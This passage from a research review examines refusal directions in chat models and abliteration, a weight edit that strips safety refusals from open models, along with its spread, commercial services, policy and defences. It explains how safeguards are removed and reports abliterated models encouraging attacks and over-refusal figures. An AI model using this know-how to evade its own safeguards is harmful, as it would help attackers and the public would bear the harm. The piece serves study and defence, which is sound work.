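This holds only until the next layer. Take $v = (1, 0)$, $r = (0, 1)$ and an activation $(3, 1)$, and suppose the next layer adds twice the first entry to the second, giving $(3, 7)$. If an experimenter first erases $v$, the activation becomes $(0, 1)$ and the next layer leaves it unchanged. Erasing $v$ therefore reduces the next layer's component along $r$ from 7 to 1, even though $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular.

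Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and erasing either one weakened the other in later layers. Erasing a new direction may therefore stop refusals partly by weakening the original one.

To exclude this route, they defined a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions $r$ and $v$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under consideration,

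$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(v)}, r\big)
\quad\text{and}\quad
\cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(r)}, v\big),$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(v)}$ is the activation when $v$ has been absent from the start of the run. In words, erasing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears. The researchers added a penalty for breaking this condition and trained a series of directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all earlier ones in the series.

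Several of these directions suppressed refusal far better than random vectors, but less well than the original difference-in-means direction, and later ones in the series were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing the first independent direction succeeded on roughly 36 per cent of JailbreakBench requests, compared with 79 per cent for the difference-in-means direction. Erasing several independent directions together worked better with each one added, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the difference-in-means direction. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained nonsense suffixes that greatly weakened the first independent direction in the model's activations, so ordinary input tokens can affect it.

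This is the best evidence that more than one direction contributes to refusal. The researchers also conclude that the directions correspond to distinct mechanisms, which is less certain. Two signals can be independent and still contribute to the same decision, for instance if a later layer triggers refusal whenever their sum is high enough. Erasing more of them would then lower the sum further, which would also explain the gains from erasing them together.

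The training data also limits the search. The researchers generated the example answers and refusals with the model itself, erasing the difference-in-means direction to get answers and adding it to get refusals. They therefore trained every new direction to reproduce the effect of the old one. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

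### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A model may say that it cannot hear an audio file, that a question is missing a detail, or that it has no childhood memories. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) builds separate difference-in-means directions for eleven categories. Six concern safety or content policy, two things the model cannot do, two incomplete or unanswerable questions, and one harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

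In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the rest.

The researchers then added each direction to three models and tested it on 200 prompts, half of which a model should refuse and half of which it should answer. They chose the prompts so that each unmodified model refused exactly 50 per cent of each half. The table gives results for five of the eleven directions. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of prompts refused among those the model should refuse, and the second is the percentage refused among those it should answer.

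| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions have the same effect, raising justified and unjustified refusals together. The figures in the table are weak evidence for this, because most of the steered models refuse nearly everything, and any two vectors with that effect would look alike. The trade-off was also similar at lower strengths, which is better evidence, although the non-safety directions took effect more gradually. There is at least one exception, since the direction for incomplete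 requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rates.

The steered models refused in different styles depending on the direction. The direction from questions that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is an AI, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Sparse autoencoders gave a possible explanation. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were active in only one or a few. Steering with the ten features most associated with a category also increased both kinds of refusal, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

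Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Joad and colleagues report that erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the non-safety categories. The geometry at the start of this section predicts this kind of difference between erasing a direction and adding one. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 100 units along one also adds 50 along the other, but erasing one removes only a quarter of the signal along the other.

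A single direction built from a broader mixture of prompts, covering all eleven categories, still reversed 87 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 70 per cent in Llama and 81 per cent in Gemma. On the same test, the main safety direction reversed only 12.5, 14.1 and 1.8 per cent. Those low figures are hard to reconcile with the report that it removed most safety refusals, and with the success rate of about 80 per cent that Wollschläger and colleagues got from a difference-in-means direction in the same Llama model. The mix of prompts may explain some of the gap, but the exact ablation figures need confirmation.

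Some differences between directions may also come from the prompts' topics. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as an invented person's phone number, and another makes a similar request that the model should refuse for safety or privacy. The other two are harmless, answerable versions of these, with nearly the same wording.

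In six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79, higher than is typical in the comparison by Joad and colleagues. These figures are at the high end because they come from the layer with the closest match in each model. A classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on the knowledge cases classified only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues propose that earlier layers determine whether a model refuses and later layers determine the reason. That would fit the shared control and the differences in style that Joad and colleagues found, though a classifier's success alone doesn't show that the model works in this order.

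Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may be harder to capture with one direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for these requests vary along more dimensions than activations for refused harmful requests. But greater variety in the harmless prompts could also produce this result, and the number of dimensions along which activations vary can differ from the number needed to control refusal.

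### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could also have several directions because refusal takes several steps. Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal, described earlier, fits this view. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. By comparison, activations from refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those from accepted requests had one of −0.14. Yet adding the harmfulness direction to Llama 3 made it refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective at this in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.

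The follow-up question that Zhao and colleagues used as a causal test gives strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not. The harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", the opposite of what a simple push towards refusal would produce. The answer stayed "No" under the refusal direction, but "No" is both the correct answer about a harmless request and the kind of word that a push towards refusal would favour. The model's judgement might therefore have changed without showing in its answer.

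Jailbreaks that used nonsense suffixes or special prompt templates often weakened the refusal signal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes weakened the harmfulness signal as well. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of answering harmful requests. The models then accepted new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal barely changed. The refusal representation was similarly stable, so fine-tuning may have changed how later parts of the model use these signals rather than the signals themselves.

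*HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that can skip layers to save computation. It gives two cases in which a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a request as harmful, but whether the model refused depended on a later decision to run or skip one layer. Over many prompts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.946, meaning that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 95 per cent of the time. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) treats an activation as a sum of separate parts for language, harm, refusal and formatting. This is useful for designing interventions, but it assumes the separation that the other experiments test.

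Detecting harm and producing a refusal are therefore at least partly separate steps. One direction could still control refusal, because blocking a late step stops the behaviour whatever happened earlier. But after the refusal direction is erased, the model may continue to represent a harmful request as harmful.

### Persona and refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, June 2026) argued that refusal also depends on the character a model adopts. Zhong and Li built a "compliant persona" vector from prompts that told a model either to give full, direct answers or to be evasive. When they added this vector at layer 20 while the model responded to 313 harmful requests, refusals fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0 to 31.9 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B.

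To find out where this happens, they combined the persona vector with other interventions. The table gives the results for Llama. An answer counts as harmful if either of two automatic judges labelled it harmful. The last column covers answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, many of which were incoherent or off-topic.

| Intervention | Refused (%) | Harmful (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
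| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Same, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 1.6 |
| Same, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 |
| Same, persona direction erased at layer 18 | 1.9 | 46.0 | 52.1 |
| Same, persona direction erased at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Same, persona direction erased at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
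| Same, persona direction erased at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal, but the persona blocks its expression in the late layers. Their main evidence is the recovery to 96.8 per cent when they erased the persona direction at layer 20. But they had added the vector at that same layer, so the erasure removed what they had just put in. Erasing at layer 18 had no effect because it came before the addition. The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative because they suggest that the next few layers gradually turn the added vector into a different answer. Even so, a vector added at layer 20 can only act after layer 20, wherever the model normally computes refusal.

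The failure to restore refusal from layer 14 is also ambiguous, because the two judges disagreed. Llama Guard 3 labelled 98 per cent of the resulting answers unsafe, but GPT-4o gave them an average score of 0.01 for harmful information, on a scale from 0 to 3. The answers may have been mostly nonsense, which earlier versions of Llama Guard tended to label unsafe.

The persona vector is partly a contrast between answering and refusing, because one instruction for the compliant persona says not to replace answers with refusals, while one for the opposite persona says to "always deflect, redirect, or refuse". This makes the vector's effect on refusal less surprising. Zhong and Li take its cosine with the refusal direction, only −0.18 in Llama, to rule out direct cancellation. But a vector with a small cosine can still cancel a signal if it is long enough. Zhong and Li rescale the vector to a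 reference length and add three times the result, which moves the activation against the refusal direction by 0.54 times that reference length. The experiment shows another way to control refusal, but not that refusal normally depends on persona.

### Whether steering vectors are unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument that no steering vector can be unique. Let $o(h)$ be the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens when the activation at some layer is $h$. For a small push,

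$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where the matrix $J$, the Jacobian, records how much each score changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. If some vector $u$ satisfies $Ju = 0$, then

$$J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.$$

To this approximation, adding any multiple of $u$ to $v$ does not change its effect on the output, so infinitely many vectors would steer the model equally well.

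The algebra is correct, but the two vectors are not competing explanations of the model's behaviour. They differ only by a part that has no effect on the model's output, and a researcher could remove the ambiguity by choosing the shortest vector with the same effect. A competing explanation would need a direction that changes the output through a different mechanism, such as the independent directions in Wollschläger's experiments.

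The argument matters for comparing steering vectors. If $u$ is perpendicular to $v$ and ten times as long, the cosine between $v$ and $v + u$ is only about 0.1, even though these two vectors have the same first-order effect. A low cosine between two steering vectors therefore doesn't prove that they work differently.

The argument also does not carry over to directional ablation. For example, if the output depends only on the first entry of an activation, adding $v = (1, 0)$ has the same effect on the output as adding $v + u$, where $u = (0, 1)$. But for the activation $(4, 0)$, erasing the direction of $v$ gives $(0, 0)$, while erasing the direction of $v + u$ gives $(2, -2)$, which leaves half of the first entry. The claim about refusal rests on ablation as well as addition, so this kind of ambiguity affects it less.

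It is also unclear how many inert directions real models have. Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the dimensions in which the activations varied, but they did not measure $J$. A model may respond strongly to a change that ordinary prompts never cause. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so most of the space would show no variation regardless of how the model used it.

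Their experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, but not refusal. They steered with $v$, then with $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector, and scored the text for the trait. The scores usually differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. However, their tables do not show how much steering with $v$ changed the scores compared with no steering. If $v$ had little effect, almost any other vector would look equivalent to it, and the small differences would be weak evidence.

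One of their results suggests that some of the steering was weak. In Llama, two sentiment vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in substantially opposite directions, yet the resulting texts had similar sentiment scores. If one vector had made the text much more positive, the other should probably have made it more negative.

The model's raw scores give a more direct test, and by this measure the added vectors clearly had an effect. For formality in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the scores even further, but the replacement is also a larger change to the activation. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart,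 so in a model with no inert directions, adding the perpendicular vector should have about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, times the effect of replacing $v$. The ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is more consistent with a model that is less sensitive to some directions.

Steering vectors are often not unique. The better evidence for this comes from very different vectors that have been shown to work, such as the nearly perpendicular pairs that Braun and colleagues found.

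### How many directions control requires

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using more directions improves control by comparing sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. An intervention counted as successful only if the model's answer remained coherent.

One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made them answer harmful ones. Using more directions brought little improvement, and in Qwen, erasing three or more began to degrade the generated text. Three ways of extracting directions all gave good control in Qwen, and two did in Llama, so again the direction that worked was not unique.

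The same directions had little effect on refusals that followed instructions in the prompt. Wang and colleagues erased the safety direction from models instructed to refuse every request, and the models still declined to explain ordinary subjects. This resembles the earlier finding that Llama 2 kept refusing when its system prompt included an instruction to avoid harmful answers. Marbut and colleagues suggest that learned refusal may depend mainly on the MLPs and instructed refusal on the attention blocks, but they did not test the attention blocks separately.

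Wang and colleagues also tried to find directions for refusal in general by comparing refusals with helpful replies to the same harmless questions. Erasing even five of these directions did not stop refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it made many answers incoherent. They conclude that general refusal has a more complex geometry. However, erasing the five directions also failed to stop Llama from refusing plainly harmful requests, a behaviour that one direction from the safety data does control. This extraction method can therefore miss a direction that exists, so its failure is weak evidence that general refusal has no simple control.

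In most of the chat models tested, one well-chosen direction is enough to suppress most refusals of harmful requests. That direction may not be the only one that works, and it may not control other kinds of refusal or represent a clear concept. An attacker needs only one working direction to remove a model's safeguards, so a developer who protects a single direction may leave others that an attacker can use.

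## Removing safeguards from open models, and attempts to prevent it

Erasing the refusal direction while a model runs requires software that can change the model's activations, and it has to be done in every session. The weight edit that Arditi and colleagues used makes the change permanent. The result, called an abliterated model (from "ablation" and "obliteration"), is an ordinary file that anyone can copy and run. People had published thousands of such models by 2026.

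### Why the change can be permanent

Directional ablation removes the component along the refusal direction after every addition to the residual stream. That component comes only from the token's starting vector and the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs. If none of these has a component along the direction, their sum doesn't either, which makes ablation unnecessary.

Each block produces its output by multiplying by a fixed set of weights. Erasing a direction is also a fixed linear operation, so it can be merged into those weights in advance. After this edit, the blocks write nothing along the refusal direction, and what they write at right angles to it stays the same. Later layers receive exactly what they would have received under run-time ablation, so the refusal rates and side effects that Arditi and colleagues measured apply to both methods.

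Removing safeguards matters most once a model's weights are public. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better-protected successor but cannot recall the copies people already have. An edited copy runs in the same software as the original, so once one person has made the edit and shared it, others only have to download the file.

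### The argument that little had changed

Arditi and colleagues estimated that their method could stop a 70-billion-parameter model from refusing requests for less than $5 of computing. Unlike fine-tuning, the method needs no training or examples of harmful answers. They acknowledged that it made removing safeguards slightly easier, but argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models, because it was already widely known that fine-tuning could remove safeguards. They also considered the models of the time fairly low-risk, but warned that this could change as models became more capable.

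Fine-tuning was cheap. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 cut its refusal rate to about 1 per cent. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which studies how terrorists use technology. The difference between $5 and $200 is trivial for a determined attacker, so the argument holds on this narrow point.

Removing safeguards by fine-tuning requires a suitable set of harmful requests and answers, and enough skill to avoid damaging the model. Those requirements may deter far more people than a cost of $200 would.

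### How far stripped models spread

Hugging Face, a large website for sharing open models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News. These counts are approximate, since NCITE (2026), a US counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, gave a lower figure of more than 5,000 in September. The NPR report also cites the centre's finding that abliterated models on the site outnumber those whose safeguards were removed by other methods.

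Software that automates the edit has probably contributed to the growth. In a Financial Times investigation carried by the Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The developer of the tool they used said that people had made more than 3,500 models with it, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures are his own, and one person may account for many downloads.

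The growth in listings doesn't show how much abliteration increased the removal of safeguards. Open models became more capable over the same period, some people who abliterated them would otherwise have used fine-tuning, and one model can appear on the site in several versions. But the method's ease probably made a difference, because it is hard to explain otherwise why it overtook the older ones. Arditi and colleagues were right about what a determined attacker could already do, but they seem to have underestimated how many other people would remove safeguards once it became easy.

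The number of stripped models is a poor measure of harm, because the first good stripped copy of a model gives everyone access to it and later copies add very little. Evidence of actual misuse is mostly anecdotal, because people run these models on their own computers, where nobody else can see the requests. NPR's examples include a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended an abliteration tool to someone planning scam calls. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an assistant, but that count covers AI tools in general.

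How much protection abliteration removes also depends on how well the model refused before. Hadley reports a pilot test in which 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, gave nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorism. Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the models, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Across all 27 models, only 57 per cent of responses were full refusals, and another 15 per cent gave the content after a warning. Compliance was 17 per cent when the user stated a wish to cause harm and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be doing research.

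Many safeguards therefore let some harmful requests through even before anyone removed them. These figures are also a lower bound on how often users could get ordinary models to comply, because each request got one attempt, with no rewording after a refusal. Still, a user of a model with its safeguards removed doesn't need a pretext or repeated attempts, which may matter for someone acting on impulse.

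The judgement that misuse posed little risk now looks weaker than the argument about fine-tuning. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the British government, puts the capabilities of open-weight models less than a year behind those of the best closed ones. Hadley notes that refusals are harder to remove from larger models and that the edit can reduce their performance, but also that researchers have already demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for a home computer, but a company with enough hardware could run a version with its refusals removed for anyone with an account.

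### A commercial service

Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025 that already sells this kind of access to a different model. The company's latest model, launched on 31 August 2026, is an edited version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Customers use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it, so they don't need the skill to edit a model or the hardware to run one.

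The company describes the edit on its website as leaving the model's reasoning and coding abilities unchanged. Ablation had some side effects in other models, so a buyer would need measurements of this model to confirm this.

The main argument for such a service is that it helps with security testing. People who defend computer systems often need to imitate an attacker, for example by writing code that exploits a weakness before a criminal does, and ordinary chat models refuse much of this work. Gizmodo reports that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, quotes a co-founder who wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible". Outside cybersecurity, the police could use a model with its safeguards removed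 to simulate a terrorist plot.

Critics reply that attackers can buy the same help. The company says its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it offers customers a moderation layer for setting their own limits. But SC Media reports that the company has not introduced robust identity checks. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about the models' tone than the information they provide, because some abliterated models cheerfully encourage a user who proposes an attack. At a demonstration in Congress, a staff member asked such a model whether to go through with the attack it had just planned, and it answered "Yes, you should".

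The legitimate need for security testing doesn't justify selling access to stripped models to people whose identity the seller hasn't checked. Some cybersecurity firms find these models valuable, but others prefer to fine-tune a model for the purpose, so stripped models may not be the best tool. A hosted service is much easier to control than a downloaded file, because the operator can check who its customers are, keep records and close accounts. Hadley argues that companies that run stripped models at scale should have a duty to look into who uses them.

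### Companies and lawmakers

Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its models for safety before release. A person close to Meta said the company does not publish models it considers a catastrophic risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. GitHub, which hosts the code for abliteration tools, bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but permits code that people could use to develop malware, citing such code's value for education and security research.

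On 22 April 2026, NCITE held a closed-door demonstration for members of the US House of Representatives. The House Homeland Security Committee republished Politico's article about it as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and received an answer in under three seconds. NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptops for members and staff to try. Representative Don Bacon, who visited, had not heard of abliterated models before.

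These demonstrations were good evidence that models without safeguards will answer anything, but weaker evidence that the models are dangerous. The danger depends on whether the answers are accurate and go beyond what a search engine would find. In Hadley's pilot, about a third of responses were judged to give real assistance beyond the results of equivalent web searches. That figure covers all the models in the pilot, most of which still had their safeguards.

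When Gizmodo reported on the hosted service in early September, no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The Trump administration had introduced a voluntary scheme for checking new models before release, but it exempted open-source models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds support in both parties for requiring developers of the most advanced models to manage risks. The firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

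Hadley proposes a more specific rule for open models. Developers would try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. They would restrict or withhold any highly capable model whose safeguards came off. He knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. He still supports open models, because they let organisations run capable systems privately and under their own country's law. The test would cost little compared with training a model, but on current evidence nearly every model would fail it. The rule would be most useful if developers had a defence that worked.

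### Longer refusals

Most chat models refuse in a sentence or two, with the same few phrases. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such uniform refusals concentrate refusal in one direction, and that more varied ones would spread it out. To test this, the researchers used GPT-4o to help write long refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines the request and explains why it is unethical. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

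They then abliterated the original and fine-tuned models, choosing for each model the direction that most reduced refusals without making too much of the text incoherent. The table gives the share of harmful questions each model refused, as judged by a larger Qwen model, and the fine-tuned models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Original: refusals before → after (%) | Fine-tuned: refusals before → after (%) | Fine-tuned: MMLU before → after (%) |
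|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. Abliteration then hurt two of the fine-tuned models more than it had hurt the originals, which lost between 0.7 and 1.6 points. Abu Shairah and colleagues interpret this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the models' general abilities.

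The gap in refusals is very large, but its cause is less clear. The main comparison is with the original models, not with models given the same amount of extra training on short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training rather than the length of the refusals. The new format also puts an overview of the topic before the refusal. A model trained this way may not need to decide whether to refuse by the end of the prompt, where researchers usually look for the refusal direction, and the text it has already written may help it refuse later. Something similar seems to happen in reasoning models, whose written chain of thought can preserve a refusal after steering.

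### Training against the loss of the direction

Another approach is to erase the refusal direction repeatedly during training and reward the model for refusing anyway, so that it has to learn another way to refuse. ReFAT and ART are two versions of this adversarial training. Circuit breakers instead train a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content, so that it cannot continue a harmful answer. (Despite the name, they are unrelated to circuits in the interpretability sense.) Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjusts the later parts of the model to read them. By Truong's measurements, this raised refusal after abliteration by only 2.16 points in Llama 3 8B and by 14.70 points in Gemma 2 9B.

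Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested these four defences, two others and one of their own on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks they used edit the weights, and the fifth supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. A classifier scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1.

A low harm score can mean that the defence works, or that the model has stopped giving useful answers to anyone. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined harm with measures of quality:

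$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right).$$

Directness is the share of answers that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. If a model has a harm score of 0.1 but only half of its answers are coherent, its combined score is at most 0.45. Latent adversarial training, one of the other two defences, lowered the harm score of Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model then refused 86 per cent of harmless requests.

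The first four columns of figures below are for Qwen 2.5 7B. The last gives the combined score averaged over the eight models (seven for the random substitutes).

| Defence | Harm, direction erased | Harm, average of five attacks | Coherence | Combined score | Combined score, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
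| ART | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Random substitutes | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Adversarial training gave mixed results. ART greatly reduced the effect of erasing the direction, but ReFAT barely did and made Qwen more vulnerable to some other attacks. ReFAT scored below the undefended model in five of the eight cases. Circuit breakers made no real difference in Qwen but helped a good deal in some other models. The random substitutes blocked the attacks but made nearly half of the model's answers incoherent.

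These comparisons may be unfair to the older defences, because Brugere and colleagues retrained each one at its published default settings, often on models for which nobody had tuned it. When they searched for better settings on Qwen, the score for circuit breakers rose from 0.46 to 0.76, which is still below INSEP's score but shows that the low scores partly reflect poor settings. INSEP also has an advantage because its inventors designed the test.

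INSEP aims at the estimate on which abliteration depends. Let $p$ be how far an activation extends along the difference-in-means direction. Training reduces

$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})},$$

where bars stand for averages. If harmful prompts average 10 units and harmless ones 0, and both have a variance of 4, then $d$ is 100/8, or 12.5. If the averages move to 3 and 1, $d$ falls to 0.5 and the two groups overlap heavily. This is essentially the square of the discriminability index that predicted how well steering vectors work. Other terms in the training objective keep the model refusing what it refused before and answering what it answered before. It therefore has to base its refusals on something other than a large gap along that direction.

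It is not yet clear whether this removes the weakness or only hides it. Wollschläger and colleagues trained new directions on ordinary models, but Brugere and colleagues did not test that attack on the defended model. It doesn't rely on the difference between averages, and might find a direction that still controls refusal.

### Defences against fine-tuning

A model that resists abliteration may still lose its safeguards through fine-tuning. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned every defended model on harmful examples for only 100 steps. The harm scores were between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. INSEP scored 0.72. None of the seven defences gave meaningful protection, though the test covered only one very small model.

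Tamper-resistant training is meant to counter this threat by preparing a model so that harmful fine-tuning teaches it little. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested such safeguards against abliteration and against supplying the start of the answer. The attack success rate rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent, depending on the case.

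Some defences against fine-tuning assume that an attacker must teach the model something harmful. Abliteration gets past them because a model trained on much of the internet already contains a lot of harmful information, and the attacker only has to stop it from refusing to provide that information. Fine-tuning also gets past some defences built against abliteration, and an attacker can use either method.

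### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can filter dangerous material, such as details of biological weapons, out of a model's training data. If the model never learns this material, it lacks the information to answer questions about it, even after someone removes its refusals. OpenAI filtered the training data of its GPT-OSS models this way, and NPR reports that in early research, filtering reduced how often models gave information that people could use to cause harm.

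Experiments on refusal provide little evidence about whether filtering works. Steering made GPT-OSS 20B answer most harmful requests, but the requests were general and mostly didn't depend on rare technical knowledge. To test filtering properly, researchers would need to remove a model's refusals, ask it about the filtered subjects, and check whether its answers were correct.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering could leave a model too "naive" to notice malicious use. This is a bigger problem for a model that still refuses harmful requests than for one whose refusals have been removed, which would help even if it noticed. Filtering also can't do much about fraud, harassment or scams, because these draw on the same knowledge of language and people that makes a model useful. And a user who has the documents that were filtered out can put them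 in the prompt. Filtering is therefore most promising for a few subjects where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and hard to find elsewhere.

### Why refusal was so simple

The partial success of these defences suggests that refusal in transformers need not depend on one easily found direction. Models trained on long refusals kept refusing after abliteration, and models trained with INSEP kept refusing although harmful and harmless prompts overlapped along the usual direction. The usual dependence on one direction probably comes from how developers train refusal. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for giving much the same short reply to every harmful request, and a single signal that triggers this reply is easy to learn. This would also explain why the direction appeared both in models trained on example answers and in models trained by preference optimisation, since both learned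 to give stock refusals.

One of Abu Shairah's measurements partly supports this explanation. If long refusals spread the signal, erasing one direction should remove less of the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, abliteration reduced that distance by 38 per cent in the original model and 13 per cent in the fine-tuned one. In Llama 2 the reductions were much closer, at 26 and 18 per cent, yet the fine-tuned model refused 93 per cent of requests after abliteration and the original refused 21 per cent. Something besides the spread of the signal must have helped the fine-tuned Llama refuse.

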